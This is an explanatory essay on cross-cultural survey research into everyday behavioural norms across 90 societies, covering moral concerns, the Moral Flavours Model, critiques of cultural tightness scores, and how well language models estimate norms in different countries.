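To find out why people object to a behaviour, the team asked respondents what someone who disapproved of it would consider the main problem. They could answer that it was vulgar, inconsiderate (bad for other people) or lacking in sense (no good to the person doing it), that the problem was something else, or that nobody would disapprove. People generally find kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema lacking in sense.

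Whether an act seems vulgar depends mostly on the act itself. Differences among the 15 behaviours account for 91 per cent of the variation in vulgarity, but only 40 per cent of the variation in inconsiderateness and 21 per cent in senselessness. Cursing seems vulgar almost anywhere, but a conversation that bothers nobody in a park is inconsiderate during a film.

The more often people called a behaviour inconsiderate or senseless in a situation, the less appropriate they rated it there (a correlation of −.95). Part of this correlation is automatic, because when a scenario is harmless, many people answer that nobody would disapprove, which leaves fewer answers for the three concerns. The type of concern also differs between acts that people disapprove of equally, and this is more informative than the correlation.

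Eriksson and colleagues' explanation of cultural differences assumes that people in different societies raise the same concerns about the same acts. To check this, they split the societies into two halves by moral values and compared the answers. Across the 150 scenarios, the two halves' answers correlated .96 on vulgarity, .92 on inconsiderateness and .88 on lacking sense, which strongly supports the assumption in general. However, each scenario received only about 326 answers to the question about concerns worldwide, fewer than four per society, so people in a particular country could see an act quite differently without the data showing it.

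### How moral values change the weight of each concern

People who agree that kissing on a bus is vulgar may still disagree about how much vulgarity matters. The team expected this to depend on what it calls *individualistic morality*. The idea comes from moral foundations theory, which separates concerns that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) from those that bind a group together (loyalty, authority and purity). A society's morality is more individualistic if its people give more priority to the concerns that protect individuals.

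The team measured this with nine dilemmas. In one, respondents said which would be right if the only choices were to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Of the societies in the main analysis, Ethiopia had the lowest score (−1.9) and Sweden the highest (1.3).

The team's three main predictions all held. People who value liberty were more permissive in general, people who care less about purity were especially relaxed about vulgarity, and people who care more about harm were relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. Individualistic morality alone accounted for 57 per cent of the variation between societies in average rating across all scenarios.

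The published coefficients allow a rough calculation of how these effects combine. They appear to apply to concerns measured in standard deviations, so "very" in this table means two standard deviations above average:

| Kind of scenario | Expected rating in Sweden minus Ethiopia |
|---|---|
| Average on every concern | +0.9 |
| Very vulgar behaviour, such as kissing | +1.2 |
| Very inconsiderate behaviour | +0.3 |
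| Very inconsiderate behaviour, in a situation that makes it much worse | −0.3 |

We would therefore expect Swedes to be more permissive than Ethiopians about most scenarios, especially vulgar ones. The gap narrows for inconsiderate behaviour and reverses in the worst settings, so Swedes might be a little harsher about someone who shouts in a library. These predictions cover only the differences that go with individualistic morality, and any two countries will also differ for other reasons.

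The pattern remained when the team allowed for national wealth, education and whether people came from cities or the countryside. It also remained when they used Claessens and colleagues' method to allow for similarities between societies that are neighbours or have related languages.

The third concern seems to work differently. Societies with a more individualistic morality were also stricter about acts that lacked sense in a situation, but this effect almost disappeared when the team controlled for how common people thought each act was. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people who rely less on traditional authorities are more inclined to treat what is normal as what is right. If so, such people might frown on someone reading a newspaper at the cinema mainly because nobody else does it.

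People are only partly aware of how much weight they give each concern. The team asked respondents how relevant each concern was to their judgements, and compared the answers with how strongly that concern predicted ratings in their society. The correlation was .84 for inconsiderateness, but only .37 for vulgarity and .25 for lacking sense.

One weakness of the explanation is that individualistic morality correlated .90 with acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. To some extent, then, the team predicted that societies that are permissive about private life will also be permissive about everyday behaviour, such as how people act on buses. This doesn't explain why some societies are more permissive about both.

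The greater strictness about inconsiderate and senseless acts could also arise because people in some societies spread their ratings more widely. If Swedes used more of the scale than Ethiopians, they would rate bad acts lower and good acts higher, and so appear stricter about anything that people disapprove of. This is plausible because Eriksson and colleagues later found that average ratings were more spread out in more developed societies (a correlation of .71). The wider spread may still reflect real differences in judgment if, as the team believes, people in those societies pay more attention to the situation. The finding about vulgarity is less open to this doubt, because a wider spread would make individualistic societies look harsher about vulgar acts, and they were more lenient.

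### Why one scale does not fit

*How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that societies that are stricter about talking at the cinema are more relaxed about laughing in a park. If tightness were one general property, societies that are strict about one would tend to be strict about the other. Talking disturbs people who have paid to hear the film, so it matters more where people worry about harm to others. Laughter in a park harms nobody, and people who value liberty have little reason to object.

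A single score that averaged the two scenarios would hide this.

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a general theory, the Moral Flavours Model, in *Same flavours, different taste buds*. In this model, a norm depends on how much moral concern a behaviour evokes overall, the type of concern (its "flavour"), and how sensitive people in a society are to each type (the society's "tastes").

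An invented example shows how flavours and tastes interact. Suppose that kissing on a bus and talking during a film evoke equal concern. The concern about kissing is 80 per cent vulgarity and 20 per cent inconsiderateness, and the concern about talking is 10 per cent vulgarity and 90 per cent inconsiderateness. If one society gives vulgarity a weight of 3 and inconsiderateness a weight of 2, its disapproval of kissing is 2.8 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2) and its disapproval of talking is 2.1. If another society gives them weights of 1 and 3, its disapproval is 1.4 for kissing and 2.8 for talking. The second society is therefore half as strict as the first about kissing but stricter about talking.

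The researchers report that their model predicts 88 per cent of the variance in everyday norms across the 150 scenarios and 90 societies. That variance includes differences between scenarios, which are much larger than differences between societies, so 88 per cent is not the share of cultural difference that the model explains. Ignoring culture and giving each scenario its worldwide average would already predict the norms well. If that method accounted for 80 per cent of the variance, for example, the model would explain 8 of the remaining 20 points.

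The same tastes also predict norms about contentious matters such as euthanasia. Across 19 such behaviours in 42 societies, the model predicts 76 per cent of the variance, which would be unlikely if the theory fitted only the quirks of one questionnaire. This suggests that someone who knew how a society judges a few well-chosen acts could make reasonable guesses about many others.

### Changes since 2000–2003

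Twelve behaviours and ten situations appeared in both this survey and the 33-nation one. The team could therefore compare 120 scenarios over about two decades in 26 societies, 22 of which were in the main analysis. The order of the scenarios hardly changed, and people still disapproved of much the same things. The average changes for nine of the behaviours, on the six-point scale, were:

| Behaviour | Change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
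|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36% |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Talking, singing and bargaining barely changed on average.

The team concluded that norms have become more permissive overall. But the estimated change is only 0.03 points after allowing for respondents' age and gender. The result also depends on which behaviours are included. A simple average of the twelve changes is about +0.06, but without crying and headphones it would be about −0.04. A safer conclusion is that people have become more relaxed about some behaviours and stricter about others.

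The growing strictness about inconsiderate behaviour is better established. The team had predicted it from modernisation theory, which holds that economic development leads people to care more about liberty and harm to others, and less about tradition and purity. *Global directions of change in moral norms* found worldwide trends in moral views that fit a different theory, moral argument theory, which holds that arguments about harm and fairness persuade people more reliably than arguments about tradition, so the norms they support should become more widely accepted over time.

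An earlier study, *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023), found the same trend when it compared new ratings with those that Price and Bouffard collected in the 1970s. Behaviours that were loud, were aggressive or took up space had become less acceptable over 50 years. The older ratings came from students and the newer ones from adults of various ages on an online panel, so some of the change could be a difference between generations or social groups. Still, finding the same trend from a different starting point makes it more credible.

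Eriksson and colleagues expected people to become more relaxed about vulgar behaviour as purity lost importance, but their model showed people becoming stricter. The researchers suggest that people may now count offending others as a kind of harm. That is plausible, but the evidence for the trend is thin. Of the three behaviours respondents most often called vulgar (kissing, flirting and cursing), only flirting clearly became less acceptable. Cursing became slightly more acceptable on average, although the researchers mention it as an example of a norm that tightened.

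People may also see flirting differently now. Many regard flirting at work as potential harassment, which makes it inconsiderate as well as vulgar. The team asked about the three concerns only in the newer survey, so it is unclear which of them people associated with flirting in 2000.

The change for headphones is easier to explain, because far more people wear them now than in 2000, and people tend to approve of what is common. But commonness can't explain every change, since people also approve more of reading a newspaper on a bus, which has presumably become rarer.

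The two surveys differed in ways that could look like a change in norms. The newer respondents were younger on average (27 rather than 30), and more of them were students. The analysis adjusted for age and gender but couldn't adjust for every other difference, such as the city where people lived. In Pakistan, for instance, the earlier respondents lived in Hyderabad, while the newer survey's collaborators worked at universities in Lahore.

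The task also changed: everyone in the older survey rated every scenario, while people in the newer one rated a random selection that could include new behaviours, such as shouting in anger. Someone who has just considered shouting at a funeral may find crying there more acceptable by comparison.

Eriksson and colleagues point out that the changes followed a consistent pattern across societies, with a Cronbach's alpha of .94. Alpha rises with the number of societies, and with 22, a value of .94 implies that the changes in two typical societies correlated at only about .4. That is still clear evidence of a shared pattern. Accidents of local recruitment could hardly have produced it, but a change in the questionnaire could have, because it would affect every society in the same way. Two surveys also can't show whether norms shifted gradually or in the past few years. A third survey with the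 newer questionnaire would help with both problems.

### Can tightness survive this?

Eriksson and colleagues present their findings as a complement to tightness theory. They suggest that we can regard societies with a more individualistic morality and more permissive norms as looser, and that their model specifies which kinds of behaviour this looseness applies to. On this view, how tight a society is about a behaviour depends on what people find wrong with it.

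Permissive societies may not be loose in the usual sense. Sweden had the highest score for individualistic morality, so it should be one of the loosest societies, but in the 2023–2024 tightness scores Swedes rated their country marginally tighter than the Japanese rated theirs. Perceived tightness was also almost unrelated to strictness in the reanalysis described earlier. The moral account therefore explains differences in strictness, but may explain little about whether people feel that their country has many clear and well-enforced norms.

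A defender of tightness could use this to argue that the survey never tested the theory, because tightness is about sanctions as well as approval, and the paper measures norms only by how appropriate people find an act. The survey included questions about perceived tightness and responses to norm-breakers, but the paper does not analyse the answers. Two societies might rate loud talking equally badly, and only one of them might throw the talker out. This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it can no longer use a country's tightness score to predict how harshly its people will judge a particular act.

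The defender could also say that general strictness still explains most of the difference between societies. In the team's model, the overall effect of individualistic morality (0.28) is about three times as large as its largest interaction with any single concern (0.10). Which society is stricter reverses only in scenarios that are unusually inconsiderate for the setting. A single score would therefore often correctly identify the stricter of two very different societies, and would fail mainly on acts that disturb other people.

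Gelfand expects even loose societies to be tight about whatever matters most to them. The moral account could help predict what that is, since people who care most about individual welfare should be strictest about harm. It is also compatible with the threat theory. If danger makes people value loyalty, authority and purity more, those values might be one way that threats make a society strict.

The grid may also leave out the norms on which tight societies differ most from loose ones. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that authority and loyalty matter in encounters between people of different rank or from different groups, but none of the 150 scenarios specifies who the people are. For example, talking at work is a single scenario that covers both chatting to a friend and contradicting the director in front of a client.

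## What a country's average says about a single judgement

Knowing that Malaysia is tight gives little basis for predicting that people there will be harsh about a man who talks during a film. The prediction assumes that tight countries are generally strict, and that generally strict countries are strict about this behaviour in this situation. The first assumption is doubtful, because the correlation between tightness and constraint fell from .55 to .05 when researchers dropped the adjustment for answering habits. The second would often fail even if the first held.

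### Three parts of a rating

We can write a society's average rating of a scenario as a sum:

rating = worldwide mean + leniency + remainder

The worldwide mean is how acceptable people across all societies find the scenario on average. Leniency is how far a society's average over all scenarios is above the average for all societies, so a strict society has negative leniency. The remainder is what is left after subtracting the other two, and is specific to that society and scenario. A society's remainders add up to zero over all scenarios because leniency already includes anything they would have in common.

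We can learn only about leniency from a single country score, because we would have to apply it equally to every scenario. An invented example shows how little this may help. It has three scenarios, rated from −2.5 to 2.5, and only two societies, so the "worldwide" mean is the average of the two.

| Scenario | Mean | A's rating | A's remainder | B's rating | B's remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
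| Laughing in a park | +1.4 | +1.1 | −0.2 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| Kissing on a bus | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Talking during a film | −1.7 | −1.2 | +0.6 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Average | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Society A's leniency is −0.1 and society B's is +0.1. A's rating of talking during a film is therefore −1.7 − 0.1 + 0.6 = −1.2.

A is 0.2 points stricter on average, but the difference varies by behaviour. A is 0.6 points harsher about laughing and 1.0 harsher about kissing, but 1.0 more lenient about talking during the film. If we guess A's rating of each behaviour from the two countries' mean for it, we are wrong by 0.43 points on average. Adjusting for A's overall strictness reduces the average error only to 0.40, and makes our guess about talking during the film worse.

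The example also shows how easy it is to seem knowledgeable about a culture. Suppose someone who knows nothing about how A and B differ guesses the same ratings for both, namely the means of +1.4, −0.6 and −1.7. These guesses correlate about .95 with A's ratings and .98 with B's, because both societies approve of laughing in a park and disapprove of talking during a film. Adding a constant to every guess to account for a society's leniency would not change the correlations, whether or not the constant was right. A language model could pass this kind of test by giving the same ratings for every country, so a fair test must also compare societies with each other, one scenario at a time.

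### How often the stricter society is stricter

Real societies may differ less erratically than A and B. A rough estimate is possible from statistics that Eriksson and colleagues published from the 90-society survey and in their later work on language models. Societies' averages over all scenarios seem to have a standard deviation of about 0.27 points, compared with nearly 0.6 for their ratings of a typical single scenario. Squaring these figures gives variances in a ratio of about one to five, so general leniency would account for about a fifth of the variation between societies on a typical scenario. Chance in who answered accounts for roughly another fifth, which leaves about three fifths for the remainders.

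Without the chance variation, a society's overall leniency would correlate at about .5 with its rating of a typical scenario. If we picked two societies and one scenario at random, the society that is stricter overall would be stricter about that scenario about two times in three, assuming that ratings roughly follow a bell curve. Predicting from overall strictness is therefore better than tossing a coin, but it is wrong too often to settle a particular case. The odds improve for societies that differ in overall leniency as much as Ethiopia and Sweden.

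General leniency looked more important in the moral account of everyday norms, but that account covered only the differences that go with individualistic morality.

Someone who uses tightness to guess which of two countries is stricter about a given scenario will be right less often, because tightness is only an indirect sign of strictness. The tighter country would be the stricter one a little under 60 per cent of the time with the original correlation of .55, and 51 per cent of the time with the reanalysed correlation of .05.

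The worldwide mean is a much better guide. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that, for someone who moves abroad, an everyday act will probably be about as acceptable as it was at home. They expect less individualistic societies to be somewhat stricter, especially about vulgar behaviour. Taking the type of behaviour into account in this way can explain some of the remaining variation.

### From a country to a person

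Even a society's exact rating of a scenario is an average over people who disagree. In the 33-nation survey, 13 per cent of the variance in people's answers about tightness was between nations, and the other 87 per cent was between people in the same nation.

Norwegians' average tightness score was 4.4 points higher than Americans', but individuals within a nation typically differed from their national average by about 7 points. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Norwegian would rate Norway as tighter than a randomly chosen American would rate the United States only about two times in three. Even for Pakistan and Ukraine, at opposite ends of the scale, the order would be reversed about one time in seven.

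National averages can still be precise. With about 200 respondents per nation, most individual differences cancel out, and the averages had a reliability of .97, where 1 would mean no chance error. So we can be confident that the Norwegian respondents scored higher on average than the American ones, but have little idea how another Norwegian would answer.

Differences between nations accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in people's constraint scores, each of which averages 180 ratings of behaviours in situations. This doesn't necessarily mean that nations differ more in constraint than in tightness. Averaging 180 ratings cancels out careless answers better than averaging the six ratings in the tightness score, and national habits in using the scale could also raise the figure for constraint. The 31 per cent applies only to a person's average, and one person's rating of one scenario depends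 much more on chance.

Both percentages may also be too high for whole populations, because the samples included few villagers or poorer people, who may see things differently.

### The ecological fallacy and a reply

Treating a group's average as if it described each member is a form of the *ecological fallacy*. One example is inferring from Singapore's tightness that a particular Singaporean will mind a stranger singing on the pavement.

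Two things can also go together across countries but be unrelated, or even go in opposite directions, across people within a country. For example, tighter countries might be stricter about singing in the street. Within one of those countries, a student who loves to sing might notice every frown and call the country very tight, while a stern neighbour who thinks people get away with too much might call it loose. The people who rate the country as tight would then be the more permissive ones. Researchers therefore have to study individuals to find out whether a relationship seen across countries also holds among them.

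Defenders of the concept of tightness reply that it was never meant to describe individuals. Harrington and Gelfand (2014), in *Tightness–looseness across the 50 united states*, regard conservatism as a set of beliefs that a person holds, but tightness as a social reality outside any one person. Hofstede defended his scores for national values similarly, insisting that they suit only comparisons between nations.

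A difference between two countries can be nearly useless for predicting one person's reaction and still matter a good deal to someone who breaks a norm in front of many people. Suppose a man sings on a bus, and 5 per cent of people in one country would object, compared with 10 per cent in another. Two people, one from each country, would probably react alike. But with 20 other passengers on the bus, the chance that at least one objects is 64 per cent in the first country and 88 per cent in the second.

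But the reply also limits how we can use the score. If tightness describes groups, we can't infer from the score what a particular person thinks of the singing. The reply also doesn't explain the remainders, because a whole busload of people may be strict in general and relaxed about singing. And it assumes that we have chosen the right group, which may not be the country.

### Is a country the right group?

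In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) argue that researchers can let a country stand for a culture only if people within the country have similar values and people in different countries have different ones. They combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lay within countries.

Differences between countries can explain even less of the variation in answers to single questions. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's data in which country explained between 1 and 7 per cent of the variation, and Hofstede had reported 4.2 per cent. Single answers vary a lot by chance, which probably explains some of the gap between these figures and the 20 per cent in the combined studies.

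We have good reason to expect countries to matter, because people in the same country usually share laws, schools and news media, and for most of history few of them travelled far. But many borders never matched the groups that lived around them. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. Migration and international media also make borders matter less. Taras and colleagues suggest it may be more appropriate to speak of the cultures of professions, of social classes, and of free and oppressed societies.

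The 558 studies cast more doubt on national scores for values than on those for tightness, because people with different values can still know and follow the same rule. Elster and Gelfand found that values hardly predicted behaviour in tight nations, which suggests that varied values and strong norms can coexist. But the studies do weaken any inference from a person's nationality to their values.

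### States and provinces

Tightness also varies between regions of one country. Harrington and Gelfand scored the 50 American states on nine indicators. Six count towards tightness, and four of those concern punishment: whether schools may hit pupils, how many pupils they hit, how many people the state executed between 1976 and 2011, and how severe its marijuana penalties were. The other two are the share of counties that ban alcohol and how religious people are. The three that count towards looseness are the legality of same-sex civil unions, how many people have no religion, and how many were born abroad.

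They converted each indicator to a common scale and rescaled the total so that the average state scores 50.

| State | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 78.9 | 1 |
| Alabama | 75.5 | 2 |
| Texas | 67.5 | 6 |
| Virginia | 57.4 | 14 |
| Maryland | 45.5 | 34 |
| New York | 39.4 | 39 |
| Oregon | 30.1 | 49 |
| California | 27.4 | 50 |

The South was the tightest region, with an average of 63, and the Midwest came next with 51. The West and the Northeast both averaged about 40. Differences between the four regions account for 64 per cent of the variation between states. But "the South" is still a rough guide, because the Census Bureau's definition includes both Maryland and Mississippi.

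All the American respondents in the 33-nation survey lived in Washington, DC, Maryland or Virginia, and the two states are near the middle of the state ranking. A visitor who relied on the national score in rural Mississippi or San Francisco would be relying on what people thought in and around the capital. The state and national scores come from different measures, however, so we can't say whether Mississippi and California are further apart than, for example, Norway and the United States.

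Like Pelto's ranking of traditional societies, the state index has the weakness of measuring norms only indirectly, through institutions. None of the nine indicators measures how acceptable people find it to argue on a bus. The index also correlates .72 with conservatism, and several of its indicators concern issues on which American conservatives and liberals disagree. Harrington and Gelfand found that people in tight states wanted more restrictions on behaviour (a correlation of .81), but their examples are condoms in high schools and same-sex marriage, so the finding is little evidence about everyday manners. Some of the indicators are also out of date. For example, same-sex marriage has been legal in every state since 2015, so civil unions no longer distinguish states.

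*Mapping cultural tightness and its links to innovation, urbanization, and happiness* (Chua, Huang and Jin, 2019) reports a survey that questioned people directly in 31 Chinese provinces. Talhelm and English later used the same survey to study rice farming. Tighter provinces had more government control, more constraints on daily life and more religious practice, much as tighter nations do.

The relationship between tightness and prosperity, however, differs at each level. Tightness had almost no correlation with wealth across the 33 nations (.05), but it correlated with poverty across American states (.67) and, as Talhelm and English found, with economic development across Chinese provinces (.59). Part of the contrast may arise because the American index measures laws and religion, while the Chinese survey measured people's impressions. Still, these differences are a reason not to assume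 that a pattern found at one level or in one country holds elsewhere. Someone who had learned that poorer American states are tighter would wrongly expect poorer Chinese provinces to be tighter too.

Using smaller units does not remove the problem, because a figure for a province or a state is also an average. Wilson and Calanchini cite research that found differences in tightness between social groups within Estonia, a country of little more than a million people. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Where You Are Is Who You Are?*, describe a study that found psychological differences even within London, where openness to new experience was highest in the centre and fell with distance from it. They also point out that people tend to move to places that suit them, which can keep such differences going. Openness is a personality trait rather than a norm, but people with different personalities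 may well differ in what they tolerate from their neighbours. If so, how Londoners on average feel about loud music on a bus may not match how the passengers on a particular bus feel about it.

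## How well language models estimate norms across societies

Researchers usually ask language models to estimate a country's average judgment, which is a poor guide to how any one person will react. The models estimate this average very well for the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 555 Americans who had rated everyday scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

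The scenarios came from an enlarged version of Price and Bouffard's grid, with 37 behaviours in 15 situations, and each person rated 50 scenarios. The researchers asked each model what average rating Americans would give each scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 per cent of the variation in the real averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. Each of the 555 people gave ratings that were further from the averages. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 98 per cent of the people.

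The comparison was not quite fair, because the people gave their own opinions and only the models tried to estimate the average. Suppose half of Americans rate kissing at the cinema 2 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 4.5, so a model that answers 4.5 is closer to it than any person, even though nobody has made a mistake. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is, rather than their personal taste. That seems right for laughing at a job interview, but less so for acts people disagree about.

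*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* describes a fairer test, in which 320 people also estimated the American averages. Six models clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as though each act were simply right or wrong. Averaging people's estimates made them far more accurate, because different people made different mistakes. Averaging the models' estimates helped little, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Combining people's estimates with the models' gave the most accurate results.

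Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Americans gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4's estimate was even lower. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as a private distraction from the service. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but all four models also rated it too low for the cinema, where it is more polite than talking at normal volume.

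In the American results, GPT-5's estimates correlated slightly better with the real averages than GPT-4.5's did, but missed them by more (0.81 points against 0.68). This is possible because a model can rank scenarios in nearly the right order while rating most of them too harshly.

### Four models and 90 societies

A model that estimates American norms well may still fail to identify how they differ from Nigerian ones. Rao and colleagues built NormAd, an early test of this kind of knowledge, from short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model had to judge whether the behaviour in each story was acceptable. Such a test can show whether a model has learned a norm, but not whether it has learned how strictly people apply it.

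Eriksson and colleagues tested how well four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimate strictness by comparing their answers with the 90-society survey of everyday norms. They prompted each model to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario from −2.5 to 2.5, and to reply with only an estimate of their average rating. They ran the prompt five times for every scenario in every society and averaged the answers, which took more than 67,000 queries per model.

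The researchers tested GPT-5 first, without any hypotheses. Before testing the other three models, they registered two predictions based on the GPT-5 results: the models would make societies look too similar, and they would identify cultural differences better for behaviour that people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models.

The results use three measures. Within-society accuracy is how well a model's estimates match the survey ratings, or their order, across scenarios in one society. Cross-cultural accuracy is how well the estimates identify which societies rate a given scenario higher or lower. Compression is the spread of the estimates across societies divided by the spread in the survey, so a figure below 1 means the model underestimates the differences between societies.

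| Model | Within-society correlation | Cross-cultural correlation | Compression | Average error (points) | Model's average rating minus respondents' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .86 | .27 | 0.49 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | .83 | .24 | 0.43 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .83 | .23 | 0.47 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .87 | .33 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

The high within-society correlations are weak evidence of cultural knowledge, because a model could achieve them by giving every country the same ratings. The cross-cultural correlations are a much better test, and they are low. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of .27 means that GPT-5 would correctly pick the stricter of two random societies about 59 per cent of the time. Someone who knew only each society's average strictness would do so about two-thirds of the time.

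Sampling error in the survey explains little of this. Perfect estimates of each society's norms would correlate at about .90 with the survey's averages. Even after correcting for that and for inconsistency in the models' answers, Eriksson and colleagues found correlations of only .26 to .40.

The compression figures mean that the models' estimates vary across societies less than half as much as the survey averages do. For a typical scenario, the standard deviation across societies is nearly 0.6 points in the survey and less than 0.3 in the models' estimates. Correcting the survey for sampling noise raises these figures only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54.

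Within each society, the models' ratings of the 150 scenarios were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as respondents' ratings, so the models exaggerated the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts. Their compression of the differences between societies therefore can't be due to a general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

The models were also harsher than the respondents. GPT-5.4's ratings were 0.64 points too low on average, which is more than twice the standard deviation of societies' overall leniency (about 0.27). GPT-5.4's estimates make an average society look stricter than nearly all the societies in the survey actually are.

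Much of the models' error therefore has little to do with culture. Judging from the spread between societies, giving every society the survey's worldwide average rating for each scenario would produce an average error of about half a point, which is smaller than that of any of the four models. The models didn't have those worldwide averages, but the comparison shows that much of their error comes from misjudging how acceptable acts are across all societies.

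The models' advantage over individuals was also smaller outside the United States. Eriksson and colleagues compared the models with individual respondents in all 90 societies. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate than 82 per cent of respondents, while the figures for the other three models were between 46 and 58 per cent. GPT-5 was more accurate than 94 per cent of respondents in one society and only 5 per cent in another. As in the American study, the comparison favoured the models because the respondents were giving their own opinions.

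### Which differences the models identify

The averages combine behaviours with very different results. This table shows GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation for ten of the 15 behaviours. It also shows how often respondents chose vulgarity when they named one of the survey's three concerns, which were vulgarity, inconsiderateness and a lack of sense.

| Behaviour | GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation | Share who chose vulgarity |
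|---|---|---|
| Kissing | .62 | 55% |
| Flirting | .58 | 46% |
| Cursing | .42 | 46% |
| Listening to music on headphones | .31 | 10% |
| Laughing out loud | .28 | 16% |
| Shouting in anger | .23 | 20% |
| Arguing | .16 | 15% |
| Using a mobile phone | .12 | 8% |
| Reading a newspaper | .11 | 8% |
| Talking | .07 | 13% |

On the same bell-curve assumption, GPT-5 would correctly identify which of two societies is stricter about kissing about 71 per cent of the time, but only 52 per cent of the time for talking, barely better than chance. The other models did well and badly on much the same behaviours, and any two models' results for the 15 behaviours correlated at .79 to .90.

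Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so the models' training data cover those differences better. This is plausible, since travel guides warn tourists about kissing in public but rarely say how people feel about newspapers. The link with vulgarity remained when the researchers controlled for how much societies differ over each scenario, and when they left out any one behaviour. But the link depends heavily on kissing, flirting and cursing, and the researchers call their interpretation provisional because they had only 15 behaviours.

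A model might also estimate norms about kissing accurately by relying on stereotypes, such as that Sweden is liberal and Ethiopia traditional, but the same stereotypes would mislead it about acts that disturb other people.

The models seemed to be more accurate for richer and more developed societies. After Eriksson and colleagues removed each model's general harshness or leniency towards a society, its error fell as the society's score on the Human Development Index rose, with correlations between −.52 and −.77. This could reflect a Western bias, but it could also reflect how widely the models spread their ratings. They do so for every society, which fits developed societies better because real ratings there are also more spread out, even if the models contain no more knowledge about those societies. When the researchers allowed for this spread and for how unusual each society's norms are,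 most of the link with development disappeared, and for some models all of it did.

A different analysis also provides evidence against the idea that the models simply know the West better. The researchers subtracted the worldwide average for each scenario and compared only each society's departures from it. For every point by which a Western society departed from the average, the models' estimates moved 0.18 to 0.29 points in the same direction, compared with 0.26 to 0.44 points for Asian societies. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the figure was highest for Asia in all four models.

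Tightness made little difference to the models' accuracy. They estimated these departures slightly more accurately for societies whose people see their own society as tight, with correlations of .13 to .29, but none of these correlations was statistically significant after controlling for world region.

### Why stretching the estimates would not help

Spreading the estimates out to correct for compression would make many of them worse, because they differ from the average in the wrong direction. If GPT-5's estimates are only half as far apart as the real ratings, we could double each society's distance from the average. But if the model rates Malaysians as slightly lenient about talking during a film when they are in fact strict, doubling that distance moves the estimate further from the truth.

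A short calculation shows how much harm this could do. It is an illustration worked out from the published averages, and Eriksson and colleagues do not report it. Take a single scenario, and assume that the model gets the average across all societies right, so that only the differences between societies matter. If *r* is the cross-cultural correlation and *k* is compression, the mean squared error, as a multiple of the variance in the survey, is:

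error = 1 + *k*² − 2*kr*

The 1 is the error from ignoring culture and giving every society the same rating. The *k*² is the error the model adds by varying its estimates, and the 2*kr* is the error it removes to the extent that they vary in the right direction. For GPT-5, with *k* = 0.49 and *r* = .27, the total is 1 + 0.24 − 0.26, or about 0.98, so its cultural adjustments remove about 2 per cent of the squared error. If we stretched the estimates until *k* = 1, the error would rise to 2 − 0.54 = 1.46, much worse than ignoring culture.

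| Model | Error with the model's own spread | Error after stretching to the survey's spread | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 1.52 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.91 | 1.34 | 0.89 |

The error is lowest when *k* equals *r*. For GPT-5, the estimates should therefore vary only about a quarter as much as the survey ratings. They vary more than they should by this standard, but still less than half as much as the survey ratings. Someone who knows little about how two countries differ should guess that they are similar, so a model with weak evidence should compress its estimates somewhat. This compression can still mislead readers who use the estimates to find out how much societies differ.

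The calculation probably understates how useful the models are, because it uses averages over 150 scenarios. The models tended to be more accurate about the scenarios on which societies differ most, so they probably remove more than 2 per cent of the error across the whole survey. For kissing, where GPT-5's correlation averages .62, estimates with the full spread would have an error of 0.76, which is well below 1, and a smaller spread could reduce it to 0.62. Allowing for sampling noise in the survey changes GPT-5's results only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.97 and from 1.46 to 1.40.

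### Prompts in other languages

Eriksson and colleagues wrote their main prompts in English, although the survey's respondents answered in local languages. A model might draw on different text when the prompt is in Turkish, so they repeated the test in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The estimates spread out but did not become more accurate.

Using local languages improved the estimates modestly. Cross-cultural correlations rose by .04 to .12, and average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. Compression fell more, with local languages closing 22 to 69 per cent of the gap between the models' spread and the survey's.

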